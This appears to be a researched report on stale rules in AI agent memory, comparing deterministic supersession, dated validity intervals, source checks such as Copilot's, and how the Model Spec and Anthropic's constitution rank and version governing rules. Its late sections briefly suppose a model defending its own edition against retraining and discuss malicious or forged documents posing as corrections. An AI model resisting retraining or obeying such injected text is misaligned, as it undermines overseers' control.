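MemStrata replaces individual values in an agent's memory. It turns a statement into a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "refund policy, period, 30 days". If a later statement has the same subject and relation but a different object, the program closes the old triple's validity interval and opens one for the new triple. This supersession is deterministic because it doesn't depend on similarity scores or a model's judgement. Search returns only triples whose intervals are still open, without calling a model to choose between versions. Retrieval took about 2.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for a system that used a model to re-rank the results.

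In *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories*, Yadav (2026) tested MemStrata on changes from real bug fixes, such as an API path moving from "/api/v1" to "/api/v2". Each change became two sentences that differed only in the value, so only their order showed which was current. A small model answered 90.8% of the questions correctly with MemStrata and 56.9% with plain similarity search. When the instructions required an answer, the model gave the old value 36.1% of the time with plain search and almost never with MemStrata.

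Yadav's company, Called It, develops MemStrata commercially, and the engine is proprietary. The test's design also favours the method, because Yadav kept only the 130 of 707 fixes in which MemStrata's own extractor could reduce both sentences to matching triples. The comparison with plain search on those 130 is fair, but the accuracy figure doesn't cover the other 82%. The fixes all concern facts about code, not rules of conduct.

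Deterministic code can still contain mistakes. An early version of MemStrata ignored capitalization and punctuation when comparing values, so it treated a change from "/API" to "/api" as a repetition and kept the old value.

Yadav later found a more serious fault. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) repeats each old statement once after the new one, as might happen when an agent opens an outdated file. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 10.8% because the program treated the latest mention as the latest change. Adding a check that never restores a replaced value raised accuracy to 97.7%, though Yadav tested it on the same cases that had revealed the fault.

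The guard would be wrong if the shop really did return to 30 days. An agent that reads "30, 60, 30" may have reopened an old PDF, in which case the answer is 60, or the shop may have reversed its policy, in which case the answer is 30. Yadav proves that no deterministic program can handle both cases if it sees only the values and their order, because the same input always produces the same output. To tell the cases apart, the memory store needs evidence of the change itself, with an effective date and an authoritative source, and it must keep that date separate from the date the agent read the text.

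### SmartVector

SmartVector, which Xu designed and tested on the synthetic policies mentioned earlier, keeps old versions in an archive but ranks passages by a weighted score:

$$\text{score}=0.35\,\text{similarity}+0.25\,\text{time}+0.25\,\text{confidence}+0.15\,\text{links}$$

The time signal is 0.05 if the date in question falls outside the passage's validity interval. Inside the interval, it starts at 1 and halves every 30 days. Confidence starts higher for an official policy than for a chat message, then falls with age and changes with user feedback. The last term is higher for passages with many links to others.

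The test has 60 policy topics with four versions each, plus 18 recent chat rumours that give a wrong value. Across 138 questions, SmartVector found the right passage 61.7% of the time, about twice as often as plain similarity. The gap was widest on questions about a past date, where SmartVector scored 70.0% and plain similarity 1.7%. But the signals SmartVector adds beyond similarity and time made it worse on this test. Similarity combined with the time signal alone found the right passage 66.7% of the time, and it returned an outdated version for 6.7% of questions about the current rule, half as often as the full system.

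The score also penalizes rules that stay in force for a long time. By Xu's formula, a 130-day-old rule has a time signal of $2^{-130/30}$, or just under 0.05, which is less than an expired rule gets. Xu's test would rarely show this, since its policies change every 40 to 90 days. A refund rule unchanged for three years is as binding as it was on the first day, so a yes-or-no filter on dates makes more sense for rules than a preference for recent text.

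### How much the code contributes

People sometimes argue for deterministic selection on the grounds that language models can't work out which of two statements is newer. The title of Reddy and Challaram's *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (2026) reflects that idea. In their method, a model lists every retrieved statement that matches the question, then code selects the one with the highest serial number. They tested it on invented facts and told the model in the prompt that higher numbers are newer. The method answered 78.0% of single-step questions correctly, compared with 67.2% when the same model answered directly from the same passages.

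The paper is now titled *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, and its latest version attributes much less of the improvement to the code. When a model chose from the list instead, accuracy was 76.0%, and on the longest memories the model and the code scored the same. Most of the improvement came from listing the candidates before choosing one. On 45 questions about long chat histories, where timestamps replaced the serial numbers, the method did no better than a direct answer (26 correct against 29). One of its failures was a question about the previous value, which code that always picks the newest value can't answer.

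Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, ran the same benchmark without a model. Their fixed program, which keeps the last statement about each fact, answered 80.25% of the 800 questions correctly. On 67 of the questions it missed, the official answer depended on a statement that a later one had overwritten. For example, one official answer gives New Delhi as India's capital, although the list of invented facts had changed the capital to Grosseto. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well a system tracks updates in a list of numbered sentences, and company policies seldom come in that form.

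The marks can be simple. *Presentation, Not Mechanism* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared memory designs on 2,907 questions drawn from sources such as GitHub discussions and Wikipedia revisions. On questions where a value had changed and then changed back, a detailed ledger of how statements relate beat an unmarked memory by 18 points. Almost all of that lead came from the ledger's tidier layout. When an unmarked memory had the same layout, the ledger led by only 2 to 3 points, which could be chance. A memory that marked each statement as live or dead beat the unmarked memory with that layout by about 9 points.

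The store has to keep retired entries to answer questions about earlier values, but Jiang and colleagues found little benefit from elaborate labels for those questions either. The agent should normally see retired entries only when it needs them, because models answer less accurately when a retired value appears beside the current one.

### Wrong and missing dates

A strict filter makes a wrong date more harmful. If somebody enters 1 May instead of 1 April, the filter withholds the right version and the agent has no way to notice the mistake. A model that saw both versions might notice it.

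Supporters can reply that recorded time lets the shop trace the damage. After the correction on 10 April, the shop can rerun its past queries against the new records and see which results differ. It could then identify and write to the customers who bought between 15 and 31 March and were told they had 30 days. A system that keeps only current rules can't identify those customers.

A missing end date is harmless because it can mean "until further notice", but a program that silently replaces a missing start date with the upload date will sometimes apply a rule too early or too late. It is safer to return "unknown" and ask the rule's owner. When whole versions are missing, a system can often still narrow down when something changed. When Stuhlmann and colleagues deleted versions until 26% remained, the share of answers that named the exact version fell from 82.2% to 19.6%, but 85.0% still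 placed the change correctly between two surviving versions.

Effective dates are easy to confuse with other official dates. *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) gives the example of an amendment that added housing to the social rights in Brazil's constitution. The amendment is dated 14 February 2000 but took effect on publication the next day. In the paper's graph, the new version's identifier uses the earlier date, so a program that read it as the start date would apply the new version a day early. Each date should therefore have its own field. A rule that starts "when the new payment system goes live" has no start date yet, so it should have no validity interval until somebody records the event.

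The filter also needs the correct purchase date. Customers write things like "I bought it just before Easter", and Sobhani and colleagues' figure of 59.7% suggests that models often make mistakes with implied dates. A shop can avoid most of these mistakes by taking the date from the order record.

### Exceptions, partial amendments and drafts

Many rules don't fit into a triple. "Refunds within 60 days, except for opened software, unless it is faulty" has no single value that a later statement could replace. Yadav's second attempt at extraction, which looked for changes in how functions are called, raised coverage of the 707 software fixes only from 18.4% to 23.8%. Yadav also didn't fully check whether the changes it found were the ones that mattered. But the case for keeping every version doesn't depend on triples. VersionRAG attaches version tags to whole passages, and an operator could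 attach dates the same way, leaving exceptions in the wording. Triples are best kept for single figures and names.

Partial amendments are harder, because "the period in section 4 is now 60 days" makes no sense without section 4. De Martim gives every article, paragraph and item its own series of dated versions. The graph records an amendment as an event that ends one version and creates another. The chapter that contains the article also gets a new version, which reuses the parts that haven't changed. The agent can then read the complete amended text, and each item includes the opening words it depends on. Someone still has to work out which provisions an amendment affects, and de Martim recommends human review of the step that splits a law into its parts.

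Dates can't show whether a rule or an exception in another document prevails, because the exception doesn't end the rule. If the shop allows 90 days for Christmas purchases, both rules are in force in December. The filter can return both if the exception carries the same key, but it will miss an exception filed under "holiday offers". *Deterministic Legal Agents* returns all the valid versions with details of their authority and leaves the agent to reason about them, which brings back some of the judgement that the filter was meant to remove. Regional policies are easier to handle because region can be another condition in the filter.

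Finally, the newest text may never have become a rule. Suppose a manager proposes 90 days in writing and the shop rejects the proposal. A program that always accepts the latest statement will still adopt it. Ranking sources by trust may not prevent this. SmartVector gave chat messages low initial confidence, but on the questions where Xu had planted a recent rumour, it scored 61.9%, the same as plain similarity search.

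The usual reply is to separate storing a text from adopting it. The store can record a draft on the day it arrives but give it no validity interval until the source of record issues an adoption notice, so the filter won't return the draft before then. Yadav adds that text inside a retrieved document can't be enough to count as a notice, since an obsolete or malicious file could then take effect just by being labelled a correction. Signed versions are one defence, discussed under the question of who may overrule a stored instruction. These measures don't help a company that settles its policies by email and never records which draft it adopted.

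## The case for checking each remembered rule against its source before use

Rewriting the memory store and dating its entries both depend on someone keeping the whole store accurate. Supporters of a third approach doubt anyone will, because agents keep adding notes and people change files without announcing it. They accept that some memories will be wrong, so they have the agent open each memory's source just before acting on it. In the shop's case, the note "refunds within 30 days, see section 4 of the policy page" could stay in memory for months after the policy changed. The agent would open section 4, find "60 days" and give the refund.

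The main argument for checking a rule just before use is that it takes less work than keeping every note current. A maintainer looking for every note that a revision affects has to search the entire store, including notes that no agent will ever use again, while an agent checking one note opens only one page. GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the coding assistant Copilot, made this case in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (2026), describing information retrieval as "hard to solve, but easy to verify". Its engineers considered a background service that would resolve conflicts and remove stale entries, but judged it too complex and expensive at GitHub's scale. The service would also still have needed a way to reconcile changes when an agent read a memory.

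Checking notes on use saves operators the most on the many notes that agents seldom use. A coding assistant collects many small observations but needs only a few of them in any session, so it has few to check. Almost every support conversation about a return needs the refund rule, however, so one edit to that note could replace thousands of lookups.

### How Copilot checks a memory

Copilot's memory entered public preview in January 2026. When an agent finds something that may help with later tasks, it calls a tool that saves the fact, a reason for remembering it, and citations to particular lines of code. In GitHub's example, a reviewing agent sees a developer update the same version number in three files. The agent saves the rule "API version must match between client SDK, server routes, and documentation" and cites one line in each file.

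At the start of a later session, the system puts the project's most recent memories into the prompt, with an instruction to check the lines of code each memory cites before applying it. The agent reads those lines on the current branch, the copy of the code it is working on. If they support the memory, the agent can use it and save it again with a new date. If the code contradicts the memory, or the cited lines no longer exist, the agent should save a corrected version. Dates alone can't show whether a memory fits the current branch, because two branches of one project can follow different conventions on the same day.

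GitHub tested the checks by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories, but gives no count of the cases. A stale memory is likely to be harder to catch than these, because its citation once supported it and may still appear to.

The company also ran an A/B test with real developers, who merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For the code-review agent, positive feedback on comments rose from 75% to 77%. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. They show that memory with checking is better than no memory, but they provide little evidence about staleness. No group of developers used memory without the checks, so the test can't separate the benefit of remembering from the benefit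 of verifying, and developers may not notice when a change they merge follows an outdated convention.

GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) went further and promised in March that the checks mean "stale or inaccurate context is never used". The engineering post says only that the agent "is prompted to verify" a memory, and a model can skip that instruction or misread a line of code.

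The design has changed since then. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026), Copilot began saving users' stated and inferred personal preferences in May, and business customers got the feature in June. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, agents can now vote a verified memory up instead of saving it twice, and vote an outdated one down when they save a replacement. Asking the agent to forget a memory only votes it down, so users have to delete it in the settings to remove it. An administrator can switch memory off for a whole project, but GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) warns that this leaves the existing facts in storage.

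### How long a withdrawn rule can survive

Copilot combines its checks with an expiry time, which is the easiest safeguard to run because it needs no access to the source. However, expiry deletes correct memories along with wrong ones, and agents have to relearn the correct ones. Expiry is also useful for routine maintenance. Microsoft (2026) said it added expiry to the memory stores in Foundry, its platform for building agents, to improve retrieval and lower storage costs.

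A scheduled refresh takes more work, since a program has to re-read every source at fixed intervals even if nothing has changed. Suppose the shop withdraws its 30-day rule at noon on 1 June and updates the policy page at once. The longest an agent's copy of the old rule can last is as follows.

| Safeguard | Longest survival | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| 28-day expiry, counted from saving | 28 days | A note saved just before noon lasts until 29 June |
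| 28-day expiry, restarted by each use | No limit | A note that agents use every week never expires |
| Daily refresh | 24 hours, plus the time the refresh takes | The old rule is gone by about noon on 2 June |
| Check on every use | The time between the check and the action | Usually seconds |

If the shop takes a week to update the page, every limit in the table grows by a week. The 28-day limit also holds only if no agent saves the rule again. If an agent reads an old PDF on 20 June and saves the rule from it, a new 28-day period starts.

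GitHub's documentation says that Copilot deletes a memory after 28 days without use, and that the timer may restart whenever an agent successfully validates and uses the memory. Expiry therefore removes only memories that agents ignore, so checking a memory against its source is the only protection against a stale one in daily use. If an agent wrongly validates a stale memory and uses it, the timer may restart and keep that memory available for longer.

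The average case is much better than the worst one. If a program renews a copy every *W* days and the rule changes at random λ times a day, then for small values of λ*W* the copy is out of date for about this share of the time:

$$\text{share of time stale}\approx\frac{\lambda W}{2}$$

If a rule changes at an average rate of λ and agents renew their remembered copies every *W* days, about λ*W*/2 of the copies are out of date at any time. This is because a copy of age *a* has missed a change with probability about λ*a*, and the average age is *W*/2. For a rule that changes once a year, just under 4% of copies are out of date with renewal every 28 days, and about 0.14% with daily renewal.

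Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, found the same dependence on both quantities in a simulated company's records. They asked an agent 180 questions and counted the stale answers, meaning those that had been true when the system last read the data but no longer were. The system refreshed user status and licence assignments daily, prices weekly, and contract terms every 30 days. Twenty-eight days after the system first copied the data, the agent gave 4 stale answers with these refreshes and 45 without them. One day after the first copy, it gave 7 either way. Contract terms produced no stale answers at 28 days even without a refresh, because they hardly ever changed. The records held facts, not rules, but operators should probably also set a rule's refresh interval by how often the rule changes rather than by how important it is.

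Estimates of how often policies change are rough. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) gives web content about corporate and policy facts a half-life of 16 days. At that rate, about 30% ($2^{-28/16}$) would be unchanged after 28 days. But it also gives historical and definitional facts a half-life of only 22 days, which suggests that its estimates partly reflect web page edits that didn't change the facts. A company can get a better figure from the revision history of its own policies.

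### Warnings and revalidation services

A system can warn the agent when a source changes, instead of checking on a schedule. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a small tool that does this, built for a project in which one developer used Claude Code to write a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation. The agents relied on 34 documents that explained parts of the program, and a table recorded which code files each document covered. At the start of every session, a drift detector reads the recent code changes and adds a warning to the agent's context if somebody has changed part of the program without updating its document.

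The script takes few resources to run, but someone still has to fix the documents it flags. Maintaining all the project's guidance took one to two hours a week, and outdated documents were still the main cause of failure. In one case, a document on combat referred to data fields that the project had replaced, so an agent routed damage calculations through obsolete code. The output looked correct, and the error was found only in testing. Vasilopoulos did not measure how well the script works. Because of its design, it will flag harmless code cleanup and miss any decision not yet put into code. Even after a warning, the agent can keep using the old document.

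Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* moves part of the decision from the agent to a policy layer. In its example, a manager tells an agent that a project called Atlas will ship on 15 December, and the date in the official schedule later changes to 18 November. The agent may remember how the manager likes summaries laid out, but it must get the date from a second agent with access to the schedule. The first agent signals that it needs a current value, and the policy layer decides how fresh the value must be. The memory service then checks the saved copy's age or version and calls the official system, which returns the current value.

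Checking each rule requires an extra call and a source that a program can query. The operator must also decide what happens when the source is unavailable. Microsoft would let the agent show the saved value only if a policy permits it, together with its source and the time it was saved. That is reasonable for a project date, but a shop that can't reach its refund policy would do better to hold the case than to refuse a customer based on an old note.

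### Changes in the middle of a task

A check at the start of a session doesn't help if the source changes an hour later. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) shows this with an agent that maintains an online shop's code. The agent reads a settings file in which orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 outside the agent's view. When asked about an order of 60, the agent says it doesn't qualify. The file is correct, and the only stale copy is the agent's earlier reading, which is still in the conversation.

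Their remedy, Concord, records the file and lines that each passage in the conversation came from. When a source changes, Concord corrects the affected passages in place if the edit is small. Otherwise, it removes them and tells the agent to read the file again. Liu and colleagues tested it on 40 factual questions. For each question, the agent read a false sentence in a file, and the test program then immediately restored the true one. The table gives the number of correct final answers out of 40.

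| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A compulsory look at the old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord's corrected conversation | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notices worked when they led the agent to check the file. In GLM 5.2's runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after a notice, but in only 2 of the 8 where it didn't. The compulsory comparison was more reliable but used 62% more tokens than doing nothing, while Concord used slightly fewer.

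Forty factual questions are a small test, and they don't show how Concord would handle a revised policy with exceptions. The prototype detects only edits made through one tool, so it would miss a change a colleague makes in another program. It also doesn't update derived copies, so if the agent had written "charge shipping on this order" in its plan before the threshold fell, that line would remain.

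An agent that isn't told a rule has changed might still infer it from its results. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this. Each agent handles a series of cases in a field such as healthcare or finance and chooses one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determines which action is best. The agent can try out invented cases to learn the rule, and it sees how well its real choices score. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. One factor stops mattering, another replaces it, and a third starts to count in the opposite direction.

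Two of the models barely beat random choice even before the rule changed. The other six immediately lost an average of 26.9 points when it changed, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100. All six finished between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could compare, the agent described the rule the same way before and after it changed. Agents were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than that a familiar factor's effect had reversed.

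Making the agents experiment more did not help. When Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of trial cases in every round, the average number of distinct trials rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but scores fell by 2 points. The agents in this study had to discover hidden regularities, whereas a written policy is easier to learn because an agent can read it. Still, the result suggests that operators can't rely on an agent to suspect that a rule has changed and look for the new one, so something outside the agent has to trigger the check.

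### Agents rarely check what looks settled

The best test of whether agents choose to check the right memory is *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), which gave agents six one-line memories about a business and let them look up the sources of two. According to one memory, a certain discount had lost customers and the company must not use it again. A later record had withdrawn this ban, and any agent that looked up the memory would see the withdrawal. The agent then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, and the discount was the tempting option.

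Across six models, agents looked up the ban in only about one in five episodes. Although the ban had been withdrawn, they still obeyed it in 77.3% of episodes in the main run and 74.7% in both a repeat run and a second business setting. When Nakayashiki spent one of the two lookups on the ban, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 of 150. In ten more models, they rose from 92 to 247 of 250. So the agents readily accepted the correction once they saw it.

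A firmly worded rule seems to discourage checking. When the same memory contained no ban, agents looked up its source about two-thirds of the time. Adding the date of the newest source record to each memory didn't help, but a single instruction to give priority to memories that state a limit on one of the options did. In a store with three such limits, the instruction raised the number of correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. The stale limit in that store applied to the tempting option, so this result doesn't show that agents given the instruction would find a stale rule elsewhere.

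The limit on lookups was artificial, and it had a large effect. Agents that could check only one of six memories looked up the ban 5.3% of the time, while those that could check four did so 88.7% of the time. A company could easily pay for six lookups, but an agent that inherits hundreds of memories has to choose which ones to check. For the most important rules, having a program run the check every time is safer than letting the agent decide.

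### Between the check and the action

Even if an agent checks a rule before every use, the rule can change in the short gap between the check and the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* with database operations such as releasing a data snapshot or granting access. Their test program changed the record between the check and the write. Unsafe writes went through in 45.5% of trials, whether or not there was a separate check first. That percentage reflects how many harmful changes the researchers put into the test, so it doesn't predict how often such changes occur in practice.

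When the safety check was part of the write itself, the database made the change only if the record still met the conditions at that moment, and none of 3,520 trials produced an unsafe write. In the shop's case, the payment system would issue a refund only if the period currently on record covered the purchase.

A simpler method blocks the write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. This also prevented every unsafe write, as long as the surrounding program stored the version number, but it blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change. The shop's agent would have to start again whenever somebody fixed a typo on the policy page. When the program relied on the version number that the model wrote in its request, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions, because some models wrote the wrong number.

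The better method protects only against hazards that someone has anticipated and written conditions for. Zheng and colleagues tried five others, and it stopped none of them. The method also requires rules that a database can evaluate. "Within 60 days" is easy to express this way, but "unless the software is faulty" requires a judgement that the payment system can't make.

### Rules with nothing current to check against

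Many remembered rules have no source that could confirm them. GitHub says that Copilot checks a remembered fact against the code, but uses "its best judgment" to decide whether a user's preference still applies. The citation saved with a preference may be a quotation from the user, which proves only that the user once said it. The shop's April lesson, "be firm with late refund requests", has no quotation. An agent could ask the user or a manager, but asking about every preference would defeat the purpose of remembering them.

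Code is also an incomplete source for rules. In GitHub's own example, the three cited lines show that the version numbers match, but not that they must. Suppose a team decides that new code will use a different logging library, while hundreds of older files still use the previous one. A memory that recommends the old library cites one of those files, so it passes the check and its timer restarts. The agent then writes another file using the old library, which later memories can cite as evidence.

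The official source may also be out of date. If Amazon's tool had checked its advice against the internal wiki, the outdated page would presumably have confirmed it. Checking a rule before use can correct an agent's copy only if somebody has updated the original and the agent knows which document that is. VS Code's documentation advises developers to keep reviewed team requirements out of agent memory and put them in project documents or instruction files, where the team already reviews changes.

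## The case for keeping governing rules out of retrieval

VS Code's advice to keep reviewed team requirements out of agent memory is a mild version of the fourth view. People who hold this view accept that an agent has to search for most of what it needs to know, but they object to making it search for the rules that govern what it may do, such as who can approve a refund or when it has to stop and ask. An agent that misses a rule about authority can make a payment that nobody approved, which is more serious than the poor answer it gives after missing a passage about a product.

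Retrieval can miss a governing rule even if the rules never change, because a search starts from the request, and many governing rules look nothing like the requests they govern. When a customer writes "the kettle I bought is too small", similarity search may well find the refund policy. But the shop's rule that agents must confirm a customer's identity before discussing an order has nothing to do with kettles, so it could easily rank below dozens of product pages. The agent probably won't search for that rule either, because nothing in the message suggests it exists. Revisions make this worse, since the search must then also find the right version of the rule.

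There are three ways to take a rule out of retrieval, and they differ mainly in how a revision takes effect.

| Where the rule sits | How a revision takes effect | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's weights | The developer trains and releases a new model | The old rule governs until then |
| In text that the harness loads on every call | Somebody edits the text | The model reads the rule and doesn't apply it |
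| In software that approves or blocks actions | Somebody changes the program or a setting | The software can't judge the case, or never sees it |

### How OpenAI's Model Spec decides which instruction applies

The Model Spec is the best-documented attempt to combine these methods. OpenAI (2025) gives every section one of five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. System-level rules also come from OpenAI, but it can send or change them in a system message. Below these are developer instructions, then user instructions, then guidelines. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override. In OpenAI's terms, a shop that builds a support agent on OpenAI's models is a developer, so the shop's standing prompt is a developer message.

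Before answering, the model is supposed to collect every instruction that might apply, from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher level, that a later message at the same level has superseded, or that look like mistakes. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. The application, not the model, labels each message with its source, so nothing written in a retrieved page can turn it into a developer instruction.

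An operator can undo this protection by accident. The shop's April lesson, "be firm with late refund requests", has no authority when it arrives as a memory search result, but if the memory system pastes it into the developer message, it has as much authority as anything the shop's managers wrote there.

The supersession rule is also narrow. An instruction gives way if "an instruction in a later message at the same level" contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. "Later" means later in the conversation, regardless of when somebody wrote the instruction. Suppose the shop sends the new 60-day rule in one developer message, and an old template then adds a second developer message that still says 30 days. Read literally, the supersession rule has the model follow the withdrawn 30-day rule. If both figures are in one developer message, the supersession rule doesn't apply, and the model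 has to work out what the shop meant. If the new figure comes from a user and the old one from the developer, the old one stands, however recent the user's message is.

An operator who relies on this rule therefore has to control the order in which the harness assembles the prompt. Sending only the current text on the subject is simpler.

### The version clause

The October 2025 edition has a separate rule for revisions of the Spec itself. In the root-level section "No other objectives", OpenAI limits the model to goals that follow from the chain of command and from "the specific version of the Model Spec that it was trained on", and instructs it to ignore previous, later and alternative versions.

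This clause is the strictest form of keeping a rule out of retrieval, because even a genuine copy of the newest edition has no force if the model merely finds it. OpenAI has placed the Spec in the public domain and invites people to reuse it, so old editions and altered copies are easy to find. An agent that searches the web may come across several, and under this clause none of them can change its goals.

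The clause fixes the rules for deciding whose instructions count, but the instructions themselves can change with every message. A model trained on last year's edition can follow a refund policy that the shop wrote this morning, provided the shop sends it in the developer message. OpenAI can also change system-level rules without retraining, by sending a system message. Only changes to the root rules require a new model, and a forged change to those rules would do the most harm.

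### The edition of 29 October 2026

Both rules probably survive in the current edition, though the evidence is better for supersession. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) works from a comparison of the old and new texts and finds the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the same five levels. It also compares the new edition with the August 2026 edition in some detail but doesn't mention the version clause, which is only limited evidence that the clause is unchanged. The comparison would also miss anything OpenAI altered between October 2025 and August 2026.

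The section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results, is certainly new. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against several risks, including that the information is out of date. It shouldn't turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so, and it must distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. A preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one.

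That last rule deals with one kind of derived copy. If an agent has concluded from past chats that a user likes long reports, and the user now asks for a short one, the agent follows the explicit request and doesn't need to know how old its conclusion is.

Standing instructions are harder, because a new request may be either a change of mind or an exception. 日本時事新聞 describes an example from the Spec in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering the cake right away and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

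The supersession rule alone would let the newer request win. The example shows that OpenAI doesn't want the newer request to win every conflict, at least where the user made the earlier request to restrain the later one. Asking takes only one message, which is reasonable for a cake but would be tiresome for every remembered preference. OpenAI reserves questions for cases that are unclear, sensitive or costly. KIberblick's example is an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

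The guidance includes no method for detecting a stale memory. It relies on the model's judgement, and a note that reads "refunds within 30 days" gives the model little evidence of whether the rule is still current.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz says the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic says it expects to revise the constitution, and gives it "final authority" where it conflicts with the company's other guidelines and training targets.

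That ranks the constitution above Anthropic's other guidance, so a more specific guideline can't quietly replace it. Unlike OpenAI's version clause, it doesn't by itself settle what a model should do when given a later edition of the constitution than the one it learned from. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, so its models, like OpenAI's, learn a new text only after a delay.

That delay may matter less for a document about character. A model trained on the previous text will still behave correctly in most cases if the revision mostly explains the same values better, but it will be wrong every time a rule comes up that the revision reversed. OpenAI's October reorganisation around values also moves partly towards this kind of document.

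### The cost of pinning a model to one edition

A model pinned to its training version can't be redirected by a forged specification, but it is behind every genuine revision until its developer retrains it. A model that accepts new editions as they appear has no such delay, and anyone who can make a document look official can rewrite its rules. (How a system might tell a real update from a forged one belongs to the question of which sources may overrule a stored instruction.)

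The more often the text changes, the more the delay matters. 日本時事新聞 counts eight editions between 8 May 2024 and 29 October 2026, or seven revisions in 904 days, about one every 129 days. A model trained on a new edition the day it came out and then used unchanged for a year would, on average, be out of date for roughly 236 of the 365 days. The latest gap between editions was only 72 days.

A model trained on an out-of-date edition often behaves no differently, because most revisions leave most behaviour unchanged. One possible exception is in the October revision, where OpenAI moved its principle on limiting side effects from root level to user level. On paper, users can now explicitly override that principle, but a model trained on the August edition would still treat it as fixed. Mowshowitz dislikes the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it has no practical effect, given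 what users could already authorise. A test would need a request that the two editions treat differently, which may be hard to find in this case.

Lag also does less damage when the outdated rule is lower in the hierarchy. The August edition had a section telling the model to use Markdown formatting, which 日本時事新聞 lists among the headings that disappeared. A model trained on that edition may keep using Markdown, but a developer can override this with one line, while nobody outside OpenAI can override an outdated root rule.

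OpenAI admits that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported. The October 2025 edition contained much the same admission, so this is a standing condition and not a temporary effect of the latest rewrite. Nor is staleness the only cause. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company lists four:

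- Training may lag behind updates to the Spec, which OpenAI usually writes to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the present.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec.
- No training process covers every situation that turns up in use.
- A model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

Only the first of these is about old rules, and some evidence suggests it is a minor part of the problem. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec. Newer models score better. OpenAI attributes this mostly to real improvement and says that measuring older models against more recent policies had only a small effect. If that is right, most of the older models' failures would also have counted as failures under their own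 edition of the Spec. But the comparison dates from March 2026, before the October reorganisation, and uses only a few examples for each part of the Spec. A suite built to measure lag would concentrate on the rules that had changed.

Outsiders have less information. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that a developer might respond to public criticism by changing its specification without changing the model, and that some behaviours in a specification may have no test. It proposes that developers publish adherence results regularly, both in the reports that accompany new models and after release, and document significant violations. To help detect stale rules, developers could also publish which edition of the specification each model was trained on. Without this, an outsider who sees a model break a rule can't tell whether it failed to learn the rule or learned an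 earlier version.

A root-level section added in October 2026 requires the model to cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and extends this to human control over future models. This matters for pinning because a model that took the version clause very seriously might otherwise think it should defend its own edition. Under the new section, the model must ignore a later edition it finds in a document, but it must not obstruct the people who retrain it on that edition.

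### Shortening the delay

A developer can train a revision into a model's weights faster by generating the training examples from the revised text instead of having people write each one. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, a model answers prompts that include the relevant rules and reasons about how they apply. The developer keeps the good answers and trains on them with the rules removed from the prompts, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them.

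This makes the examples quicker to write, but the developer still has to train the model, test it and persuade customers to switch. The training has to remove the old habit as well as add the new one. Examples drawn only from the new text may not cover every situation in which the old rule shaped behaviour. OpenAI says that techniques like deliberative alignment help but are "not a complete solution". Newsroom America reports that the company is exploring new ways to train models on the Spec's values and principles, and will share results later.

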